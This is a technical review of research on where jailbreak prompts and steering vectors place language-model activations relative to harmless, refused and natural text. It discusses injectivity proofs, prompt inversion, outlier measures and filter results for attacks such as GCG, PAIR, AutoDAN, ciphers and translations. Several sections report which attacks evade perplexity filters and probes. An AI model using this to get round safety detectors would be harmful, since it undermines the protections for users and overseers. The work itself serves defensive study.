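| Case | Reachable set | Natural-text region | Benign region | Safety-trained region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request with a gibberish suffix | Inside | Probably outside | Probably outside | Outside, unless training included such suffixes |
| Harmful request in the past tense that the model answers | Inside | Inside | Unclear, since it resembles a question about history | Probably outside |
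| Steered activation | Almost surely outside | Depends on the vector and its strength | Depends on the vector and its strength | Depends on the vector and its strength |
| Plainly worded harmful request that the model refuses | Inside | Inside | Outside | Inside |

The past-tense request is on-manifold if "the manifold" means the natural-text region and off-manifold if it means the safety-trained region, so two researchers could make the same measurements on it and report opposite conclusions.

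The plainly worded request is a useful control. It lies outside the benign region because harmless prompts don't ask for such things, yet it is not an attack and the model handles it correctly. A detector fitted to harmless prompts might therefore flag most jailbreaks only because they concern harmful topics. To show that jailbreaking itself moves activations somewhere unusual, a study has to compare jailbreaks with plain harmful requests as well as with harmless ones.

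*A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) notes that steering a model by adding a fixed vector may move its activations out of the region where it can produce fluent text. In the paper's experiments, stronger steering had more effect up to a point, beyond which the text quickly became repetitive and improbable. That suggests the activations had left the natural-text region, although poor text is only indirect evidence of where they were.

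### Why steering leaves the reachable set

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proved that different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token, a property called injectivity. Mishra and colleagues build on this result in their proof that steered activations almost surely match no prompt.

Their argument starts with two different prompts $s$ and $s'$ and the squared distance between their activations, as a function of the model's parameters $\theta$:

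$$g(\theta) = \lVert h(s;\theta) - h(s';\theta) \rVert^2$$

The usual components of a transformer are real-analytic (around every point, they equal their Taylor series), so $g$ is too. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, which a draw from a continuous distribution has zero probability of hitting. Finding a single $\theta$ for which the two activations differ rules out the first case. Nikolaou and colleagues construct one, for example by making an attention head attend only to the first token where the prompts differ.

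A randomly initialised model thus avoids a collision between $s$ and $s'$ with probability one. They also show that a step of gradient descent cannot move a continuous distribution of parameters onto a set of measure zero, so training doesn't create collisions. Because there are finitely many prompts, the result holds for all pairs at once. It can fail if someone deliberately sets the parameters, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding.

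They also looked for collisions in real models and found none among 100,000 prompts, which make about 5 billion pairs. The two closest activations in Llama-3.1-8B were 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 after the last. They then took the ten prompts with the closest activations, appended every token in the vocabulary to each and compared all the resulting activations. This gave more than 343 billion pairs per model, and again they found no collisions.

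If every prompt has its own activations, it should be possible to recover the prompt from them. The SipIt algorithm does this one token at a time. It tries tokens at the first position until one reproduces the recorded activation, keeps that token and moves on to the next position. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without error. Ten of those prompts were random strings of tokens, which belong to the reachable set as much as any sentence does.

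Mishra and colleagues ask whether an activation $h(s)$ plus a steering vector $v$ can equal the activation of any prompt. The simplest case is a random $v$. The reachable set is finite, so only finitely many values of $v$ lead from $h(s)$ to another point in it, and a random $v$ has probability zero of being one of them. This would hold even if some prompts shared an activation.

Researchers rarely steer with random vectors, however. They usually use a difference between average activations, as Arditi and colleagues did for refusal. A vector of this kind depends on the same parameters as the activations, so it could in principle always lead to a reachable point. To exclude this, Mishra and colleagues apply the earlier argument to

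$$g(\theta) = \lVert h(s';\theta) - \left(h(s;\theta) + v(\theta)\right) \rVert^2$$

The vector is a combination of averaged activations, so this function is also real-analytic. They again construct parameters for which the function is not zero, and conclude that the steered activation almost surely differs from the activation of $s'$.

Their construction assumes that no position has the same token in every prompt in a set. This assumption fails at the template markers where Arditi and colleagues took the refusal vector, because every prompt shares them. Subtracting one set's average from the other's largely cancels the shared tokens, so a small change to the proof would probably cover this case.

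An adversary can also force a match by choosing the steering vector $v = h(s') - h(s)$, which moves the activation of $s$ exactly onto that of $s'$. But steering normally adds the same vector at every token, and Mishra and colleagues prove that the two sequences' activations almost surely differ again at the next position.

This result does not apply to an edit that uses a different vector at each position. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) points out that the effect of changing a prompt can be written as a separate change to the activation of each later token. Making exactly those changes would always produce reachable activations, but it would require knowing the prompt in advance.

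### Two searches for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also used SipIt to search for matching prompts in three small chat models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. They tested one vector that suppresses refusal and another that gives the model an "evil" persona, with ten prompts for each. SipIt recovered the prompts from natural activations, where the distance for the correct token was close to zero. On steered activations, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt because no token had a distance close to zero.

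They then took the nearest token at each position anyway. Even with strong steering, this usually recovered the original prompt, and the model answered it normally.

Mishra and colleagues add the vector at one layer, where the activations depend only on earlier layers that the vector has not affected. At each token of the prompt, the steered activation therefore differs from the original by exactly the added vector, and the distance between them grows with the steering strength by construction. The measured distances do show that the activations of other candidate tokens are even farther from the steered activation, but not that the steered activation is unusually far from natural text in general.

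SipIt also covers only a tiny part of the reachable set. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, but a steered activation could resemble one that occurs later in a longer prompt.

In a second search, Mishra and colleagues placed up to 64 examples of a model complying with harmful requests before the test request, and measured how far the resulting activations were from the steered ones. The distance was smallest with no examples. In Llama-3.2-1B it rose as they added examples, even though the model often stopped refusing with 32 or 64 of them. In the other models it rose only slightly. The examples and the steering vector can thus have similar effects on behaviour through different activations.

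However, the distance includes every change that a long prompt makes, and much of that may be unrelated to refusal. Repeating the measurement with 64 harmless examples would show how much comes from length alone.

### Near misses

The theorem excludes an exact match but doesn't establish how close the nearest reachable point is. Similarly, a random real number is almost surely irrational, but there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it. The reachable set is finite, so it can't come arbitrarily close to every point, but with $10^{102}$ prompts of only 20 tokens it could come close to many. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of how close to future work.

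Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, searched for text whose activations come as close as possible to steered ones. In one experiment, the steering vector made a model answer English questions in German. For each question, a search algorithm adjusted 20 added tokens to reduce the distance to the steered activations, measured only at the marker tokens between the question and the answer, and at four layers. The distance fell quickly at first and then levelled off above zero. Even so, with the added tokens, four models with up to 4 billion parameters answered 87% to 100% of the 30 questions in German. The model that scored 87% answered 90% in German when given the steering vector itself.

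So an exact match was unnecessary. German is an easy case, because a plain instruction to answer in German would have the same effect. When Akar tried a vector that suppresses refusal, the added text often removed the wording of a refusal but much less often made the model comply fully. The distances were similar to those in the German experiment, so distance alone did not predict whether the text would produce the behaviour.

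Two different activations can also have the same effect on later tokens. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, Zhu and Zhu (2026) compared adding a token to the prompt with changing the activation of a token already there, and measured the effect on a single attention head. Under certain conditions, some change to the activation gives exactly the same head output as adding the token. If the activation at the position that reads this output then changes, the two outputs differ by at most an amount proportional to that activation's distance from a set of activations where they match exactly. Zhu and Zhu prove this only for attention at one layer, with the surrounding activations held fixed.

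The proofs also assume real numbers, whereas actual models store numbers with limited precision. An activation of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits. Choosing a token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15 bits, so beyond roughly 4,400 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible activations, and some prompts must share an activation (a collision). Finding a collision by chance would be practically impossible. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) found no collisions among sampled prompts at full precision or with 8-bit activations, but found a small number with 4-bit activations, mostly in deeper layers.

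If "the manifold" means the reachable set, every jailbreak written as text is on it and almost every direct edit to the activations is off it. This distinction is useful for threat models, since a user of a chat website can only send text. But it puts gibberish suffixes, past-tense requests and ordinary conversation in the same category, so it cannot explain how jailbreaks work. For that, researchers need one of the other three sets, which they have to estimate from samples.

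### Estimating the other regions

The same few methods can estimate all three regions. A method fitted to harmless prompts estimates the benign region, and one fitted to a broad sample of web text estimates the natural-text region.

The most common measure is the Mahalanobis distance. A researcher collects sample activations, computes their mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how much the activations vary in each direction, and then calculates for a new activation $h$

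$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

In one dimension, Mahalanobis distance is the number of standard deviations from the mean. In many dimensions, it gives more weight to deviations in directions where the samples vary little. It can therefore detect an activation that has moved in a direction where natural activations hardly vary, even if the activation is close to the mean in ordinary distance.

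The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ is hard to estimate in thousands of dimensions. For activations of 4,096 numbers, it has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and the estimate cannot be inverted unless there are more samples than dimensions. Researchers can reduce the number of dimensions first or adjust $\Sigma$ to make it invertible. Either choice strongly affects the low-variance directions, where off-manifold activations are most likely to deviate from the data.

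The formula also treats the region as a single ellipsoid. Suppose the samples form two tight, equal clusters at $-1$ and $+1$ on a line. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is about 1, so the empty midpoint has a distance of 0 while every sample has a distance of about 1. If refused and answered prompts form separate clusters, an activation in the gap between them can look normal.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) shows that activations have structure their mean and covariance don't capture. The paper compares activations from random positions in web text with synthetic ones drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance. The two groups have the same average squared Mahalanobis distance, but natural activations usually grew in length as they passed through the models' next layers,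 while synthetic ones often shrank.

A simple threshold on this growth separated the two groups almost completely. The AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation, reached 0.965 in a Qwen model, 0.983 in a Llama model and 0.997 in an OLMo model, each at its best layer. So an activation can pass a Mahalanobis test and still differ clearly from anything that text produces.

As the synthetic activations passed through further layers, they gradually behaved more like natural ones. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, in which the layers draw unusual activations towards "basins", regions where nearby activations move closer together. If so, an activation could be outside the natural-text region at layer 10 and back inside it by layer 20, and a study that measures only one layer may miss the departure.

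One study found that Llama 3 8B Instruct has a refusal basin and a compliance basin along the refusal direction. Moving the activation at a single token into the refusal basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request. The researchers suggest that steering generally moves activations from one natural basin to another. If so, a steered activation could lie in or near the natural-text region even though no prompt produces it. But they identified the basins along particular circles through the activation space, and two activations in the same basin on one circle may differ in thousands of other directions.

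A more flexible approach is to learn a probability density $p(h)$ and treat activations where the density is low as outliers. The Gaussian is the simplest case, and its log density is a constant minus $D(h)^2/2$. Mixtures of Gaussians can represent several clusters, and neural networks such as diffusion models can represent more complicated shapes.

An activation can have high density and still be atypical. For a Gaussian in 4,096 dimensions, density is highest at the mean, where the Mahalanobis distance $D$ is 0, but nearly all samples have $D$ between 62 and 66. A nonlinear change of coordinates can also reverse which of two activations has the higher density. Density models more flexible than a Gaussian fit the shape of the distribution more accurately, but they need far more data and are least reliable where samples are sparse, which is where the outliers are.

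Nearest-neighbour methods don't assume that the region has a particular shape. They store a large sample of activations and measure the distance from a new activation to the closest one in the sample, or to the $k$-th closest. If that distance is large, the new activation counts as outside the region.

In high dimensions, close neighbours are rare even for normal points. On the sphere that Gilmer and colleagues used, even the closest two of 10,000 random points were almost as far apart as a typical pair. The problem is milder for real activations because they vary less evenly than points on a sphere. But the number of samples needed to find close neighbours still grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension, so a rare but harmless prompt may look like an outlier only because the sample contains nothing like it.

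In *How to track your tangent space*, Mackey, Rinderspacher and colleagues (2026) tested whether nearby activations can be used to find the directions that lead along the surface of activations. They trained a very small network, with 16 numbers per activation, on two tasks whose geometry they could work out. The estimated directions were noisy because the nearby activations often belonged to different parts of the surface. They think collecting enough activations from a large model would take too many resources to be practical.

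They had more success when they started from neighbouring token embeddings and calculated how small changes to those embeddings would alter the later activation. In the small network, this recovered the true directions almost perfectly. However, the method describes responses to small embedding changes that don't correspond to text.

A single distance threshold may also be too crude, because the geometry varies by direction. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) compared distances between neighbours with overall distances in three subspaces of the residual stream. A small subspace that carries fine distinctions between prompts was tightly folded, while one with thousands of dimensions was nearly flat. The distance to a neighbour in the full space combines distances in both, so differences in the larger subspace can obscure those in the smaller one.

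Local intrinsic dimension uses neighbours differently. On a smooth surface of dimension $m$, the number of samples within a small distance $r$ of a point grows roughly as

$$N(r) \approx C\, r^{m}$$

so $m$ is the slope of $\log N(r)$ plotted against $\log r$. Doubling the radius gives four times as many neighbours on a sheet and eight times as many in a solid. An activation that leaves the surface may have neighbours in unusual directions, and a detector can look for the resulting change in $m$.

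The estimate becomes unreliable when $m$ is large. *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis* (Robinson, Dey and Chiang, 2025) reports an estimated dimension of about 53 around the embedding of the token "#" in GPT-2. With $m = 53$, the count would rise from one neighbour to all of GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens while the radius grew by only 23%, so the slope has to be estimated from a very narrow range of distances. Even a perfect estimate would not show that a point belongs to a particular manifold, since two separate regions can have the same dimension.

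### Whether activations form a manifold

All these methods are easier to interpret if the activations lie on or near a smooth surface. Strictly speaking, the reachable set is not such a surface, because it consists of separate points. A claim about a manifold is therefore about an idealised surface that passes near those points, and recent papers have reached different conclusions about whether a smooth surface fits them.

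Robinson and colleagues turned the growth formula into a statistical test. On a smooth surface, the plot of $\log N(r)$ against $\log r$ should be a straight line over short distances. They also tested a looser hypothesis that allows for thickness, under which the slope may fall as the radius grows but should not rise. A sheet of paper, for example, looks three-dimensional at distances smaller than its thickness and two-dimensional at larger ones.

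Robinson and colleagues applied both tests to the token embeddings of GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. All four models had tokens where the test rejected a smooth surface, and all but Pythia also had tokens where it rejected the looser hypothesis. They acknowledge that a very sharply curved surface could produce the same result. But such a surface would be of little practical use, because its local directions would change within a very short distance.

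Token embeddings are the model's input, whereas jailbreak studies mostly examine middle and late layers. Robinson and colleagues argue that adding context does not reliably remove the irregularities. But they treat a prompt as a list of separately embedded tokens, so their argument is little evidence about the single vector that a middle layer computes from the whole prompt.

*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes instead that the activations at each layer lie on a smooth, connected manifold, and that the token embeddings lie on the manifold at the input. This is compatible with the test results, because an irregular set can still lie inside a smooth manifold. But the claim is weak unless the manifold is low-dimensional and gently curved, because the entire activation space is also a smooth manifold, and no activation can leave it.

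Smooth surfaces seem to exist for some concepts. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) fitted a surface to a model's activations on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Steering along this surface moved the model's answers smoothly from one day to the next, while steering in a straight line between two days produced combinations of answers that the model does not normally give. The experiment covers simple sets of ordered concepts, so it does not establish that a similar surface exists for all text.

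Mackey and colleagues work out what the geometry would be if a common hypothesis about language models were true. On this hypothesis, an activation is the sum of a few concept vectors $c_j$, chosen from a very large number and each multiplied by a positive strength $a_j$:

$$h = \sum_{j \in J} a_j c_j, \qquad a_j > 0$$

Here $J$ is the small set of active concepts. The activation for "Paris", for example, might combine France, capital cities and art, but not baseball. With three active concepts, changing their strengths moves the activation within a three-dimensional piece. If one strength falls to zero, the activation reaches an edge where that piece meets a two-dimensional one.

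The whole set is then a collection of flat pieces of different dimensions joined at sharp edges. Mackey and colleagues also consider a version in which some concepts are curved, as the days of the week appear to be. In both versions, the directions along the set depend on which concepts are active, so giving a single codimension for the whole space would be misleading.

This matters for prompts that combine familiar things in a new way. Suppose a harmful request and a particular style of writing both occur often in ordinary text but hardly ever together. The activation for a prompt that combines them would lie on a piece of its own, far from most samples, and a nearest-neighbour detector would probably flag it as an outlier. The activation is on the manifold if the manifold includes every combination the model can represent, but off it if the manifold includes only combinations that occur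 in ordinary text.

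## Where jailbreak activations lie

Several research groups have compared the activations that jailbreaks produce with those of harmless prompts and of plain harmful requests, which the models refuse. The groups agree that jailbreaks move activations away from those of refused requests, but disagree about where the activations end up.

### The boundary around refused requests

Gao and colleagues derived their "safety boundary" from 20,000 harmless instructions, 8,556 harmful requests and 3,951 jailbreaks from seven attack methods. They recorded Vicuna-7B's last-token activation in every layer and plotted the results with multidimensional scaling, which preserves the distances between points as closely as possible. In the plots, jailbreaks overlapped little with harmful requests, and the shift was largest in the early and middle layers.

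They also confirmed the shift with a measurement that doesn't depend on a plot. At each layer, they found a ball that contains 80% of the harmful requests, and fewer than 40% of the jailbreaks fell inside it. If jailbreaks were distributed like plain harmful requests, about 80% of them would fall inside.

However, the ball only measures distance from refused requests. An activation outside it could lie in a region that ordinary text doesn't produce, or among the activations of harmless prompts. Gao and colleagues describe jailbreaks as being in an "unmonitored space" in their main text, but as shifting into the benign space in a figure caption. In the middle layers, they found jailbreaks closer to harmless prompts. The sample is also uneven. AdvPrompter, an attack in which a language model adds text to the request, supplied 1,872 of the jailbreaks, while PAIR supplied only 110.

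In another test, the researchers pushed the activations of harmful requests in random directions. Without a push, the model refused more than 99% of the requests. The refusal rate fell as the pushes got longer, with a steep drop over a narrow range of distances that they interpret as the boundary. But a random push almost surely leads to an activation that no prompt produces, and jailbreaks may work differently. The researchers also counted every answer without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack, so incoherent text would count too. The drop came at longer distances in deeper layers, but that may only be because activations grow in length as they pass through a model.

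Gao and colleagues also showed that earlier results depended on small samples. *JailbreakLens* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used 100 prompts of each type. When that many were plotted, a straight line separated harmful from harmless prompts, and most jailbreaks fell on the harmless side. When Gao and colleagues plotted 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts, no straight line separated the two groups, and half of the jailbreaks lay with the harmful prompts. *EEG-Defender* (2024) found jailbreaks close to harmless prompts with 60 of each type, but with 500 of each, the jailbreaks lay apart from both groups. *Jailbreak Antidote* (2024) found jailbreaks between the two groups, but with 500 of each type, the jailbreaks lay on the harmful side.

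Larger samples contradicted all three results but did not produce a consistent new one. The studies also used different attacks and plotting methods, which may have affected the results as much as sample size did.

### Clusters by attack type and a shared direction

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) compared activations for the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak, which kept the topic fixed. They used 352 requests, 26 types of jailbreak and seven chat models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and took the activations from a middle layer.

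The 2024 version of the paper plotted these differences for four models at layer 16 or 20. Differences from the same type of jailbreak clustered together, even for GCG, whose gibberish suffix was different for every request. In the two Vicuna models, jailbreaks with similar content also lay near each other, such as those that ask for a poem and those that hide the request among distracting tasks.

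They then averaged the differences into one vector for each type of jailbreak:

$$v_j = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{s \in D} \left( h(s_j) - h(s) \right)$$

Here $D$ is a set of 282 requests, and $s_j$ is the request $s$ with jailbreak $j$ applied. In the four models that were easiest to jailbreak, all these vectors had positive cosine similarities with one another, averaging 0.49 to 0.66 depending on the model. Suppose that each vector, scaled to length 1, is the sum of a common part and an individual part, and that all these parts are perpendicular to one another. The cosine similarity of two vectors then equals the squared length of the common part. On this assumption, the common part would make up about half to two thirds of each vector's squared length.

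Some of the similarity between jailbreak vectors could arise simply because a transformer's activations tend to point in similar directions. Ball and colleagues therefore built two control vectors, one for translating the request into Italian, which rarely produced harmful answers, and one for happiness. Both were much less similar to the jailbreak vectors than those vectors were to each other. But many jailbreaks add long instructions to a request and neither control does, so part of the similarity may still come from length.

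They also tested whether the common part affects behaviour. For jailbreaks that had succeeded, they subtracted a vector from the activations at every token, often one from a different type of jailbreak. The average success rate fell from 100% to between 0% and 14%, depending on the vector and the model. Subtracting a random vector of the same length lowered it only to between 57% and 71%. The GCG vector stopped every jailbreak they tried it on, including those written in fluent English.

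This is weaker evidence for a shared mechanism than it looks. In most of the models, the jailbreak vectors point partly away from the direction of harmful requests, so subtracting one is similar to adding the refusal vector of Arditi and colleagues, which makes models refuse even harmless requests. In Qwen 14B, nearly every vector reduced the success rate to zero, but the model also lost 16 percentage points on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

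Ball and colleagues removed the harmfulness direction from the vectors and repeated the test to see how much that direction contributed. In Vicuna-13B, the average success rate after steering rose from 2% to 48%, closer to the 66% for a random vector. In MPT-7B, it rose only from 5% to 7%. The harmfulness direction therefore accounted for much of the effect in Vicuna but almost none of it in MPT.

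They conclude that jailbreaks usually lower the model's internal signal that a request is harmful, but that this is not the only mechanism. The size of the reduction did not predict success. Asking for a poem lowered the signal more than most jailbreaks did, but it worked on only 33% of requests in Vicuna-13B. Asking the model to play an evil confidant lowered the signal much less in Qwen and worked on 96% of requests.

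In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) found that attacks had less in common. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts covering 35 methods and ran them on five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained probes, small classifiers that take an activation as input, to predict whether an attempt would succeed. When the training data included every method, the probes were more than 80% accurate in three models and at least 70% accurate in the other two.

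They then trained probes on the ten most successful methods, leaving out one at a time and testing on it. Average accuracy ranged from 41% to 79%, depending on the model and the type of probe, and the probes did worse than guessing on many of the omitted methods. They conclude that different attacks exploit different features, though they don't rule out a universal feature that their probes were too simple to find.

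This is consistent with the shared direction, because Ball and colleagues compared jailbreaks with plain requests, whereas Kirch and colleagues compared successful jailbreaks with failed ones. A component that occurs in both successful and failed attempts would appear in every jailbreak vector but wouldn't help a probe predict success.

The probes may also have learned to identify the jailbreak method rather than the reason it works. On Ministral-8B, the median method succeeded 26% of the time and the best more than 90%, so a probe can predict a lot about success just by identifying the method. This doesn't help with methods absent from its training data. The probes did capture something that affects behaviour, since steering guided by a nonlinear probe raised the rate at which the models complied with 100 plain harmful requests from 21% to 41%. But jailbreaks written as text may not change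 activations in the same way as steering.

### Signals of harm and of agreement

If jailbreaks simply made a harmful request look harmless, the model should no longer represent it as harmful. In *JBShield*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested this on five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using 850 harmless prompts, 850 harmful requests and 32,600 jailbreaks from nine attacks. They paired harmful and harmless prompts at random and subtracted one prompt's activation from the other's at a given layer. They call the direction that accounts for most of these differences the toxic concept. They applied the same procedure to jailbreaks and plain harmful requests to find what they call the jailbreak concept.

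To interpret a direction, they looked up which tokens it would make the model more likely to produce. At layer 24 of Mistral-7B, the direction from harmless to harmful prompts promoted "caution", "warning" and "disclaimer", as did the direction from harmless prompts to GCG or PAIR jailbreaks. The direction from plain harmful requests to PAIR jailbreaks promoted "yes" and "sure". They conclude that the model still represents jailbreak prompts as harmful, but that the jailbreak adds a second signal that outweighs the first.

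The evidence for this varies by attack. For jailbreaks that users had posted online, the words included "understood" and "received" but no clear warning. For Puzzler, which hides the request behind indirect clues, the words were mostly meaningless. The jailbreak concept for GCG also produced fragments such as "CHANT" and "plaat" rather than words of agreement.

As a control, Zhang and colleagues took 850 role-play prompts made by AutoDAN, an attack that evolves readable prompts through many small changes, and replaced the harmful request in each with a harmless one. In three models, their test for the toxic concept was positive for fewer than 10% of these prompts, as it should be. In Mistral-7B and Vicuna-13B, it was still positive for 81%. Either these two models represent the role-play text itself as harmful, or the test partly measures something other than toxicity.

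Ball and colleagues found a weaker harmfulness signal in jailbreaks, while Zhang and colleagues found that the signal was still recognisable. Both findings can be true if the measurements mix harmfulness with refusal. Ball and colleagues took their main harmfulness direction from the end of the request, where Arditi and colleagues found the signal that controls refusal. When Ball and colleagues averaged over all the request's tokens instead, the harmfulness signal weakened less in every model except MPT-7B. This fits the finding in *Minionese* that models represent harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse.

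He and colleagues looked for signals of refusal and agreement in individual attention heads, the units that make up a layer's attention component. In Llama-2-7B, they identified one head in layer 21 whose output favours "Sorry" as the next word and one in layer 26 whose output favours "Sure". The table shows the average strength of each signal, on a scale where the refusal head scores 1 on plain harmful requests and the agreement head scores 1 on harmless prompts.

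| Prompts | Agreement head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| GCG (gibberish suffix) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PAIR (fluent rewriting) | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| ReNeLLM (request inside another task) | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| CodeChameleon (code completion) | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| GPTFuzz (altered handwritten templates) | 0.07 | 0.28 |
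| AutoDAN (evolved role play) | 0.02 | 0.76 |

The attacks differ more in He and colleagues' figures than in their summary, where every attack strengthens agreement and suppresses refusal. GCG and PAIR add full agreement but leave the refusal signal intact. AutoDAN adds almost no agreement and weakens refusal only somewhat. DeepInception prompts produce almost exactly the same signals as harmless ones.

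On these two heads, DeepInception lands among harmless prompts, as expected if jailbreaks move activations along the data manifold. GCG and PAIR produce a combination of activations that neither harmless nor plain harmful prompts produce on average, which looks more like movement off the manifold. But ordinary text may well produce the same combination, for example when someone asks a legitimate question about a dangerous subject. He and colleagues did not test such questions.

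Across the five models, they also found that a probe was more likely to classify jailbreaks as safe when these heads showed more agreement and less refusal, with correlations of 0.64 to 0.79. Some correlation is unsurprising because they used the probe's direction to choose the words for scoring the heads.

### Gibberish and fluent text

An attack that produces gibberish seems the most likely to leave the natural-text region. The usual measure of how improbable a text is for a language model is its perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens $t_1, \dots, t_T$, it is

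$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left( -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}) \right)$$

A perplexity of 50 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between 50 equally likely tokens. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that computes perplexity with GPT-2, a small, older model, and flags prompts above a threshold. The table shows the share of jailbreaks it flagged. For GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, the prompts differ between columns because these attacks adapt to the target model.

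| Jailbreaks | Mistral-7B | Vicuna-7B | Vicuna-13B | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 33% | 47% | 79% | 79% | 85% |
| AutoDAN | 0% | 1% | 1% | 10% | 23% |
| PAIR | 1% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Posted by users | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Template with optimised suffix | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Translation into Zulu | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Base64 encoding | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

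Gibberish suffixes and fluent jailbreaks clearly differ in perplexity. Gao and colleagues saw a similar contrast with a filter based on perplexity and prompt length. On Vicuna-7B, the filter raised the refusal rate from 4% to 78% for GCG's gibberish suffixes, but only from 30% to 40% for PAIR's fluent prompts. It also lowered the average helpfulness of answers to ordinary instructions from 3.5 to 2.2 on a five-point scale, presumably because it blocked many harmless prompts.

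But high perplexity is a poor sign that a text is unnatural. The filter flagged Zulu, a human language, because GPT-2 was trained mostly on English. It flagged none of the text in Base64, an encoding that turns text into a string of letters and digits most people can't read.

Averaging over tokens can also hide a gibberish suffix. Suppose a suffix has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is about 707 if the suffix follows a request of 20 tokens with an average probability of 1 in 50. The perplexity is only about 25 if the suffix follows a readable template of 500 tokens with an average probability of 1 in 20. This may be why the filter missed every prompt that combined a template with an optimised suffix.

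Improbable text may still produce probable activations. At the end of the prompt, GCG resembles fluent jailbreaks. Its two attention-head scores almost exactly match those of PAIR in Llama-2-7B, the toxic concept derived from it gives nearly the same words in Mistral-7B, and the jailbreak vector derived from it reverses fluent jailbreaks in three models. Models are also trained on plenty of garbled text during pretraining.

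But all these similarities are in a few directions at one position. GCG activations could still be unusual in the thousands of other directions. They could also be unusual at the suffix tokens and become more normal by the end of the prompt, especially if later layers correct unusual activations, as Finlayson and colleagues suggest.

### What plots and reference sets hide

The most recent of these studies suggests that jailbreaks don't share a single location. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, plotted activations from Llama-3.1-8B for seven families of attacks, including GCG, AutoDAN, ciphers and translations, alongside four sets of harmless prompts. One set, XSTest, contains harmless questions that sound harmful. The families occupied different regions, and some overlapped with harmless prompts, including those from XSTest. Dang and colleagues caution that the plots can't establish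 whether the attacks share a direction in the original activation space.

They used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a sample varies most and keeps only the first few, here three. PCA never increases the distance between two activations. If $P$ is the projection onto the directions it keeps, then

$$\lVert P h - P h' \rVert \le \lVert h - h' \rVert$$

Groups that lie apart in a PCA plot also lie apart in the full space, but groups that overlap may be far apart in directions that PCA has dropped. Methods such as t-SNE, which tries to keep close neighbours together, can increase distances, so a gap between groups in those plots may be misleading.

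A two-dimensional PCA plot drops the low-variance directions, which matter most for this question. Suppose ordinary activations have a variance of 100 along two directions and 0.01 along a third. A jailbreak that moves the activation by 1 along the third direction puts it ten standard deviations from the mean. If jailbreaks make up a tenth of the sample, the variance along that direction rises only to 0.1, so the plot will leave it out and the jailbreaks will appear to lie among ordinary prompts.

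Plotting activations in two dimensions may explain a disagreement between two of the studies. Gao and colleagues concluded from their plots that no straight boundary separates harmful from harmless prompts in most layers of Vicuna-7B. He and colleagues trained probes on the full activations of Llama-2-7B, and from roughly the tenth layer on, these classified about 99% of new prompts correctly. The studies used different models and prompts, but a two-dimensional plot can easily hide a boundary that exists in the full 4,096 dimensions.

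Comparisons in the full space have another problem, which is that the prompts differ in more than whether they are jailbreaks.

| Study | Jailbreaks compared with | Other differences |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Harmless instructions and harmful requests | Topic, length, style |
| Ball and colleagues | The same requests without the jailbreak | Length, added instructions |
| Kirch and colleagues | Failed jailbreaks | Attack method |
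| Zhang and colleagues | Harmless instructions and harmful requests | Topic, length, style |
| He and colleagues | Harmful requests and harmless rewrites of them | Length, added instructions |
| Dang and colleagues | Four sets of harmless prompts | Topic, length, style |

Many jailbreaks are far longer than a plain harmful request, so a classifier could separate the two by length alone. A difference in topic can also make two sets of prompts easy to separate. Dang and colleagues chose a layer for their defence by measuring how well a statistic of the model's attention separates harmful requests from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The AUROC came close to 1 in some models, but a statistic that separates harmful requests from mathematics problems may not separate jailbreaks from ordinary requests for fiction.

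Even if jailbreak activations were perfectly separable from those of harmless prompts, this would not show that jailbreaks leave the natural-text region. A probe can presumably separate French prompts from English ones, although both are ordinary text. None of the six studies compares jailbreaks with a broad sample of human writing, so their results mostly concern the benign region and the activations of refused requests.

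### Measuring distance from ordinary text

To tell whether jailbreaks push activations off the data manifold or along it, researchers would need to measure how far jailbreak activations lie from those of ordinary text. The sample of ordinary text should include web pages, code, fiction and conversations in many languages, in the same chat format and with the same range of lengths as the jailbreaks.

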